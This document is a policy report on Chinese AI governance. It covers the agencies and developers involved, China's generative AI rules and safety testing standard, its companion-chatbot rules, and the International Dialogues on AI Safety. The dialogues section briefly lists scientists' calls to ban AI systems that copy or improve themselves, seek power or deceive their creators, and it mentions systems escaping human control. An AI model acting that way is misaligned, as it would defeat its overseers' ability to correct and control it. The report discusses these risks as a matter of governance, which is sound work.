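# Engaging Chinese AI development: policy options for governments and researchers abroad, and the evidence behind them

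## Who shapes Chinese AI and what outsiders can influence

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments and researchers outside China can respond to the Chinese systems by talking to Beijing, testing Chinese models, learning from Chinese rules, or imposing export controls. Export controls forbid the sale of goods such as advanced AI chips to certain buyers, or require a licence for it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Many Chinese developers release theirs as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so a Chinese laboratory's choices directly affect users and regulators elsewhere.

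The right response depends a good deal on who makes the decisions in China. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gives one of the more detailed accounts in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. He warns that parts of it are informed speculation, because outsiders can barely follow the turf wars between agencies.

### Party, ministries and state laboratories

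The Chinese Communist Party holds the real power and directs the government through commissions of senior leaders and party committees inside state bodies. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, such as those of 2017 and 2025, but seldom handles regulatory detail. The bodies one level below it issue almost all AI regulations.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public-facing AI services. It led the drafting of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-made content, and it enforces them. It also serves as the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. Its main job is still controlling content at home, and as far as Sheehan knows, its officials have little experience of technical talks with foreigners. Over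 roughly two years, its subordinate bodies have widened their focus to include cyberattacks, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and loss of human control. The Greek news site Enikos, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, says in *Κίνα* that China published a third version of its AI safety governance framework in September 2026, with new material on agents and self-improving systems.

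The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates AI policy between departments. The leadership apparently gave it that job after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but never announced the decision, so it is unclear from outside how the coordination works or how effective it is.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI. Its research academy, CAICT, tests and certifies products and helps set standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 plan, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mainly advised the top leadership on science and funded large projects. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy, with its arms control department coordinating. The security services also have a role. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called for a comprehensive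 system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

These bodies often act jointly, so a foreign government that persuades one ministry has usually persuaded only one of several signatories. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* lists the CAC, the NDRC and the education ministry among its co-authors. Trivium China, a research firm, reported in May 2026 that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had jointly issued opinions on AI agents.

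Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most technically capable of the state-backed research bodies. It trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, a large platform for evaluating other developers' models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory and CAICT both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Those institutes include the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests AI models. Sheehan finds it unclear whether the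 association has any power beyond that of its members.

### The main developers

Companies build most of the leading models. The sketches here draw on Graylin and colleagues and on *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a National University of Singapore survey of the industry.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. It is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and intends to keep its models open-weight.
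- Alibaba, also in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models and is one of China's largest cloud providers. It keeps some models closed, which people in the industry describe as a business decision.
- Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and set off a new American argument about Chinese open-weight models. It has allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.
- Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has trained a version of one on Huawei's chips.
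- MiniMax, in Shanghai, is a smaller model company. Chinese chipmakers advertise their hardware as ready for its models, as they do for those of the four firms above.
- Tencent, in Shenzhen, makes the Hunyuan models and can distribute them through its consumer and business networks.
- Baidu, in Beijing, combines its ERNIE models with a search engine and driverless taxis.

Graylin found that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as complying with government rules, and that several complained the existing rules were already burdensome. That makes the state's priorities especially important.

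### The policy line since 2017

Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment attribute the shifts in those priorities to how confident the leadership feels about Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. Beijing tightens control when both look strong and loosens the rules to encourage growth when both look weak.

In 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The leadership believed that the country was behind, had seen state-led development work in 5G telecoms, and wanted new sources of growth. Funding took priority, and there was little regulation. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11 percent in 2016. People in American technology and defence noticed the plan at once. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer,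 American fears of losing such a race date from the plan.

China turned to regulation once its firms dominated the world market for facial recognition and economic growth had rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021. Many in the party thought that strict rules would not hold the technology back. They also worried that algorithms that pick each user's news could displace the top stories officials had chosen. The CAC's rules for recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022 and those for deepfakes in January 2023. By then the mood had changed, because ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, growth in 2022 had dropped to 3.1 percent, and Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips. When the CAC proposed very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was softer.

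DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, restored the leadership's confidence. Party leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of the company's staff reportedly surrendered their passports. But the economy had not made a similar recovery, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. For the first time since 2017, the two drivers, the leadership's confidence and the economy, pointed in opposite directions. The Carnegie scholars did not predict which would prevail.

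Slow growth is also the main reason for AI Plus, a campaign to use AI throughout the economy. It first appeared in the government's 2024 work report, but in mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment scholars still described it as a rallying cry without a plan. The State Council issued a plan that August, with targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI-equipped devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Kong and Li describe how the October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) then put AI at the centre of national development.

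Progress toward those targets is hard to check. MIIT officials said in December 2026 that over 30 percent of large industrial firms now use AI, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. But the targets are for devices and agents rather than firms, and the figure comes from a ministry that promotes the programme.

New safeguards have accompanied the push for adoption. In November 2026 the State Council's General Office issued an 18-point plan that asks companies to assess AI's effect on employment, warn workers in advance and help them retrain (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment had risen sharply over two years among the public and, as best outsiders can tell, among senior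 officials. Beijing seems to be promoting and controlling AI at the same time, rather than alternating between the two. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks it has worked this way since 2023.

### Where outsiders have leverage, and four schools of advice

Events abroad have changed Chinese AI policy several times, though seldom through persuasion. An American product launch led the NDRC to get involved in AI, and American sanctions strengthened the case for domestic chips. Foreign experts had some direct effect in 2024, when they told Chinese contacts that China would need a safety institute even to be considered for a new international network. This eventually led to the creation of CnAISDA.

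Talks run into a problem that Sheehan finds throughout the system, which is that the people best placed to deal with Americans often hold little power, while those with power often lack the experience or desire to do so. Talks are usually labelled by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track II talks involve only unofficial experts. A Track II meeting might well change how a Shanghai laboratory tests models, but it cannot commit the CAC to anything.

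Analysts disagree about how outsiders should use this limited leverage. One school favours parallel safety work without binding deals, which Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risks for its own reasons, and the two compare methods. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* specifies that under this approach neither side adopts a safeguard only because the other has promised to do the same or made some other concession. The approach can easily include an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI accident or attack.

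Advocates of competition and denial want the largest possible lead over China. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argues that a large lead would give democracies room to slow down safely. The tools are export controls and measures against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

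Supporters of verified international limits want governments to agree on a ceiling, for example on the compute used to train a model (processing power, often counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Such treaty proposals depend mostly on verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping the rule without having to trust it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues more cautiously that the two governments should at least explore a slower pace together.

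Beijing says that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance, that developing countries should share in the technology, and that nobody should restrict access to it. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was itself considering export restrictions on advanced models. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as two versions of containment.

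Much of the disagreement is about what China wants. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) concludes from policy documents and company behaviour that Beijing is pursuing both wide adoption of AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. By contrast, Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese companies are short of compute and believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, so they worry more about supply chains and social stability. If Chan is right, there is less reason to fear a Chinese race to AGI, but also less reason to hope that Beijing will accept a slowdown, because it sees no imminent crisis to avert. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that officials pushed back against the idea, while Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical but did not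 reject it.

### What the evidence can show

Disagreements like this persist partly because each kind of evidence leaves something out. Official texts show what the leadership has approved and which wording lower officials can invoke, and the order of signatures gives a rough ranking of the agencies. But the texts don't show whether anyone has acted on them. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major party meeting, called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers took this as evidence that the government would formalise its work on frontier safety, but the Carnegie Endowment scholars note that months then passed without clear signs of a government-connected institution for it. Drafts need even more care. Chinese scholars have written two model AI laws, but neither has legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s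 AI Governance*.

Interviews can correct the texts. At the Shanghai conference a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on AI safety could have been the researcher's own, while contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. But interviewees know only part of what is happening. Laboratory leaders reported no pressure to close their models in the same month that the press reported possible export restrictions. Graylin and colleagues leave open whether nobody had told the leaders, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrow. Interviewees also have interests. Several said that chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, which may be true, but they would want the controls lifted anyway. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, talked to a dozen foreign specialists, who are one step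 further removed from the people who decide.

Model tests measure what a system does under set conditions. Analysts use them to estimate the capability lag, the time it takes another group of models to match a leading model's performance. The same gap can look very different depending on how people describe it. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) describes Chinese models as almost on par with American ones, whereas Qian stresses that evaluations over the past year consistently put them behind. Tests of released models also provide no information about unreleased ones or a developer's intentions.

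China regulated AI early and its developers then did well, and Sheehan concludes that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation. This before-and-after comparison supports only the weaker claim that detailed rules and fast progress can coexist. We can't tell from it how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules, because chip controls, state money and the shock of ChatGPT all arrived in the same few years. Singer suggests in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that Western governments treat AI Plus as a live experiment, and the same caution applies there.

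Historical analogies mostly show that something is possible. Graylin cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which Washington and Moscow signed while expecting to remain adversaries. The agreement is good evidence that cooperation does not require trust, but a poor guide to whether two governments would recognise an AI incident as readily as a near-collision between warships.

Expert polls measure what a group believes and how much its members disagree. A poll of foreign specialists about Beijing's intentions is evidence of those intentions only to the extent that the specialists are well informed.

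Engineering studies can show that a device or monitoring method would work under stated conditions, but they leave open whether it performs as well in daily use and whether a government would let anyone install it. The design of Huawei's Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 chips into one system, impressed visitors in Shanghai. Paul Triolo, who walked through it with a Huawei engineer, still expects Moonshot and Alibaba to keep their largest training runs on Nvidia hardware until the Huawei system has run reliably for a sustained period, or until Nvidia chips become too risky to depend on.

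## China's rules for generative AI: what other regulators can learn

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI since 2021. The most important for developers is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central regulators issued on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). It took effect that August, and technical standards and official notices have since filled in much of the detail. The easiest way to see how these rules fit together is to follow one public chatbot through the system.

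### One chatbot, from training data to registration

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A company in Hangzhou can therefore build a chatbot and use it in-house without registering anything. Once it launches the chatbot to the public, its training data must also comply, so it needs to plan for the rules early.

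Article 7 requires lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property and, in most cases, consent for the use of personal information. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the numerical limits and took effect on 1 November 2025. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a company must check a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting data. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company cannot use the source. It must sample again after collection, with the same 5 percent limit, and then filter everything that remains using keywords, classification models or manual checks. It can use foreign data, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

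At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must then contain none of the 31 types of risk listed in the standard, so up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 could fail. The test questions cover risks such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, the question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and the keyword library at least 10,000 entries. To limit excessive caution, the standard also requires the model to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, which it must refuse.

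This standard is formally only a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants to register has good reason to treat it as binding.

Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures don't define that phrase, but it seems almost certain to cover a popular chatbot. The company starts the filing with its local cyberspace office and completes it with the national CAC. If an app merely calls a model that someone else has filed, its developer only needs to register with the local office.

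By 31 October 2026, the national list had reached 1,245 services, with another 955 apps or functions registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). September and October added 133 services and 224 apps. These figures count services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). One company can file several.

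Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Foreign companies go through the same process. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026) reports that Apple won approval for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026, and that Shanghai's regulator announced their registration for tablets and laptops in November. Apple had trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's help.

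### Labels and duties after launch

The company must label the chatbot's output. Article 12 of the Measures refers to the deepfake rules for this, and more detailed labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment describes explicit labels, which are visible notices that AI made the content, and implicit labels, which are tags in the file's metadata. The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the formats and, unlike the safety standard, is mandatory. The company must also show users which registered model the app runs on, with its filing number, either prominently in the app or on the product's details page.

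Article 9 makes the company responsible for the chatbot's output, as if it had produced the content itself. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the chatbot, the company must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, keep records, and report that too. Other articles will be more familiar to European readers. Article 11 forbids the company from collecting unnecessary personal information and gives people a right to have their data corrected or deleted, and Article 15 requires a complaints channel with published time limits.

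Article 19 lets inspectors ask where the training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithms work. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Regulators do use these powers. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. These totals are weak evidence about enforcement against the largest developers, since a campaign can reach 14,000 products by acting mostly against small apps.

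### How officials write the rules

Chinese officials describe their approach as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They have issued a series of narrow regulations, each reusing tools from earlier ones. The European Union instead passed one comprehensive AI law. China considered a similar law, but put it off when it wanted its companies to catch up with ChatGPT.

China softened its generative AI rules between the draft of April 2023 and the final text that July. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly alongside other large companies. The final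 text requires developers only to take "effective measures" to increase those four qualities in training data, not to guarantee them.

Officials then left the detail to TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, which has close links to the CAC. TC260 issued a preliminary draft of its safety requirements in October 2023, a technical document in February 2024, a draft national standard in May 2024 and the final standard in April 2025. The February document added a clause requiring companies to assess the supply-chain security of the hardware and software behind their models (CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). The final standard has much more detail than the May 2024 draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission.

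About forty organisations drafted the final standard. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, MiniMax, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies know what is technically feasible, so their involvement probably makes the tests more workable, but it also means they helped write tests that they will later take. A regulator elsewhere would want to know who argued for which threshold, and the published standard lists the drafters but not their arguments.

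Officials had the labelling regulation and its standard ready on the same day, which Chinese policy experts celebrated as a "pioneering breakthrough", according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. With the generative AI rules, companies had to wait several months for TC260 to tell them how to test a model.

China's piecemeal approach may not last. Merits & Tree's bulletin for July 2026 reports that the NDRC wants to speed up work on a national AI law.

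### From content control to companions and agents

The registry began with the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which included some consumer protections as well as controls on information. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists a ban on using people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices and a requirement to let users turn personalisation off. Parts of the rules were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", but the rules gave officials practice. According to Sheehan, regulators had only a crude grasp of algorithms when they first met companies in 2022, and years of designing tests and reviewing results have made enforcement more streamlined and reasonable.

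Regulators later used the same tools for other problems. The CAC's deepfake rules were partly meant to protect official information from convincing fakes, and the labelling rules that grew out of them also help ordinary users tell whether a video is real. In February 2026 regulators cracked down on false information that carried no AI label, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin for that month.

Companion chatbots are the clearest case of this widening. In September 2025 the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a document from a key standards body that catalogues AI risks, named "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among them. The CAC published draft rules that December. Singer and Sheehan describe what the draft contained:

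- Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. After two hours, users would see a reminder to take a break.
- If a user clearly brought up self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse.
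- Minors and elderly people would have to name a guardian or emergency contact, and a chatbot could not imitate an elderly user's relatives.
- Providers could train models on users' conversations only if each user separately agreed. Existing standards allow this unless the user opts out, so Singer and Sheehan expected officials to soften or drop the proposal.

The CAC and four other departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They forbid providers to pass users' conversations to third parties and set security requirements for every stage from deployment to the end of a service (GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026)). The rules protect adults as well as minors. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, covering adults is particularly important in China, where more than half of the 323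 million people aged 60 and over live in homes their children have left.

The hardest question was which chatbots the rules should cover. The draft applied to products that simulate human personality and "engage in emotional interaction", which could describe almost any chatbot if the user is upset. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a test based on the chatbot's behaviour rather than the product type. A conversation would count as emotional, and the rules would apply, if at least two of three conditions were met: emotion recognition is switched on, its results change the model's answers, and the model shows a "structured empathetic style". The test is ambitious, and it would be useful outside China because lawmakers in California and New York have also left it somewhat unclear whether their companion laws cover general chatbots.

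There is less to say about agents because regulators issued their joint opinions only in May 2026, and Sheehan describes the safeguards as still emerging. Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, explained the official caution by saying that "current agents are not yet mature" (AI News (2026)). The filing procedure already covers AI that runs on phones. etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) names three such services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, that completed the procedure in September.

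### Did the rules slow innovation?

American opponents of AI regulation often say it would give China the lead. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing new models, telling reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a scaled-back version in June, with voluntary testing thirty days before release. Sheehan replies that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up during that time.

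The table lists the rules alongside model releases and the number of services that completed national filing each year. The filing counts for 2023 and 2024 come from the Carnegie Endowment, and those for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figure is the CAC's October total minus the 748 services MLex counted by the end of 2025.

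| Year | New national filings | Rules and standards | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | Deepfake rules (January), Interim Measures (August) | Ernie Bot, by invitation (March) |
| 2024 | 238 | TC260 technical document (February) | Stronger open models from Alibaba and Tencent |
| 2025 | 446 | Labelling rules (September), safety standard (November) | DeepSeek-R1 (January) |
| 2026, to October | 497 | Companion rules (July) | Kimi K3 (July) |

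The rules didn't stop Chinese companies from building strong models or launching large numbers of products. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reports more than 700 million users by June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier. But opponents of regulation could cite the same history, because Chinese companies caught up after Beijing had softened its draft rules, partly out of fear for the country's competitiveness. The Chinese government itself seems to have believed that stricter rules would do harm.

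The catch-up has several other possible explanations, including Sheehan's own argument that talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. Sheehan uses the same argument to explain why American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. His argument is plausible, but it implies that China's success is weak evidence for or against its regulations.

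Another explanation is that the rules are lighter in practice than on paper. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the safety standard, given the "cutthroat competition" and how quickly companies release new models. Singer and Sheehan also describe three years of streamlining to protect competitiveness. But companies did wait for approval and change their products, so the rules have had some force.

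I find the exemption in Article 2 more important than either of these.

The registration rules apply when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can spend a year training and refining a model before it has to file anything. The rules could easily delay products while having little effect on the research behind them. Sheehan's claim about "innovation" covers both, but the evidence for it is much stronger for research than for products.

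The state also supports the industry with subsidies and protection from foreign competition. Shanghai offers companies vouchers that help pay for computing power, use of other firms' models, and training data (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026)). Article 20 of the Measures lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they don't comply, which shields Chinese chatbots from some of their strongest competitors. A country that copied the testing rules without the subsidies or the closed market might get a worse result than China has.

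Investors do not seem put off at the moment. Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 182 percent of the total for all of 2025, according to an official report cited in Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). But the catch-up happened well before this boom, so the boom can't explain it.

The documented burdens of the rules fall mainly on products. Early on, some companies waited several months for approval, and others switched from generative AI to industrial applications after seeing the requirements. Nobody seems to have counted how many switched or what they would have built. The companies that succeeded are easy to see, which makes the rules look more harmless than they may have been.

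The companion rules had a more visible downside. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen shut down their user-created agents, the characters that people design and talk to, on the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its version in June. Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* reports that Doubao sent users to another ByteDance app, but they could not take their chat memories with them. Whether this was a loss depends on how people were using the characters. According to the same article, a MiniMax product manager said 80 percent of users of an earlier companion app had sexually explicit or borderline conversations with their characters.

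The evidence is consistent with Sheehan's carefully worded claim. A delay of several months hurts a start-up but does not dramatically slow a national industry. A stronger test would compare Chinese companies that had to register with similar companies that did not have to because they sold only to industry.

### What other regulators could borrow

The registry is probably the easiest part to copy. With a public list of filing numbers, users can find out which model an app runs on, and regulators can find every registered app that depends on a faulty model. The two levels also make sense because small developers don't have to repeat tests that the model's maker has already done. A government could adopt both features without regulating political content.

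The tests are also worth studying because they specify what to sample and what counts as a failure, so another tester can repeat them. They include a rule against refusing harmless questions, which is a good idea and is missing from many safety tests.

The 90 percent pass mark would be a poor standard for dangerous capabilities, because a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of ten would be a disaster. It makes some sense for censorship, since a chatbot talks to one person at a time and the Carnegie scholars suggest that an occasional slip about Tiananmen threatens the party much less than a viral post. The figure also pools all 31 risks, so a pass doesn't show whether the failures were about politics, discrimination or something else. Chinese companies have had more freedom to set their own policies on frontier risks, and sixteen of them announced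 voluntary commitments on those risks around the time DeepSeek-R1 was released.

Foreign regulators could also write standards jointly with industry and issue rules one problem at a time. Sheehan thinks the US has made a start on joint standards with CAISI, whose technical staff have already tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators can correct narrow rules faster than a comprehensive law, but a company may then face half a dozen overlapping sets of obligations.

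Other parts depend on the Chinese political system. Article 4 requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values and forbids content that harms the nation's image. The vague trigger in Article 17 gives officials wide discretion, and the duty to report users gives chatbot companies a policing role. Companies also cooperate with regulators partly out of fear. Those whose staff have reportedly had to surrender their passports are unlikely to contest an inspector's request for access to training data.

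Critics conclude that the whole system is an instrument of political control and a bad model for democracies. They are right about its origins. Sheehan agrees that the primary goal of the 2023 rules was to keep AI within China's controls on information, and that the US shouldn't copy them, because many parts conflict with American values on free speech and the limits of state power. But he argues that what he calls the regulatory and technical infrastructure is still worth learning from, and that Chinese experts borrow American policy ideas without difficulty. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reject China's approach as a model but still want the US government to ask the same questions about emotionally persuasive AI.

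Some of China's regulatory tools are easier to separate from their original purpose than others. A filing number or a metadata tag works the same way whoever designed it. Pre-release testing is harder to separate, because a government that can block a chatbot for unsafe answers can usually also block it for answers the government dislikes. A democracy that adopted such tests would need a closed list of risks, published results and a court that could overrule the regulator.

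California and China have both written rules for companion chatbots, so the two systems can be compared directly. California's law, signed in October 2025, requires chatbots to remind users to take a break after three hours, while the Chinese draft sets the limit at two. Both require chatbots to direct users to help if they are at risk of self-harm. For enforcement, California relies on users suing for damages, while China relies on the CAC. Singer and Sheehan suggest that lawsuits may work well for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats. When they wrote in February 2026, nobody had tested either approach at scale.

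## Scientists' dialogues and China's AI safety association

China's binding AI rules deal mostly with content and consumer products. Concern about catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted pandemics or systems that escape human control, reached Chinese policy separately, through a small group of scientists and former officials who talk regularly to foreign colleagues. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this concern among Chinese technical experts back to the late 2010s. It reached policy documents in 2021, when a committee advising the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which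 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Five meetings of scientists

The best-known meetings since then are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first one in October 2023, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. The table draws on the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

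| Date | Place | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | A ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, and research into verification |
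| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

In Beijing the scientists called for limits on what developers build, and later, in London, they focused on a threat from third parties. They predicted that criminals and terrorists with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They asked for legally binding capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. For open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, they wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. This request would affect Chinese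 companies more than most.

The scientists justified the change of subject by saying that offensive cyber capabilities were improving quickly. Another reason may be that rivals can discuss a common enemy more easily than limits on each other's laboratories.

The signatories also came to include more people from industry and government. The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research joined in Beijing, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a co-founder of the developer StepFun and a researcher from Anthropic among those who signed in Shanghai. It also lists two people from CAICT, the research academy of the industry ministry (MIIT).

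Ideas also moved from East to West. In July 2024 Xue Lan led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the Venice signatories built their statement around the same phrase.

### Other unofficial talks

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and brings experts together, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Such talks vary a good deal in who attends and how technical they are.

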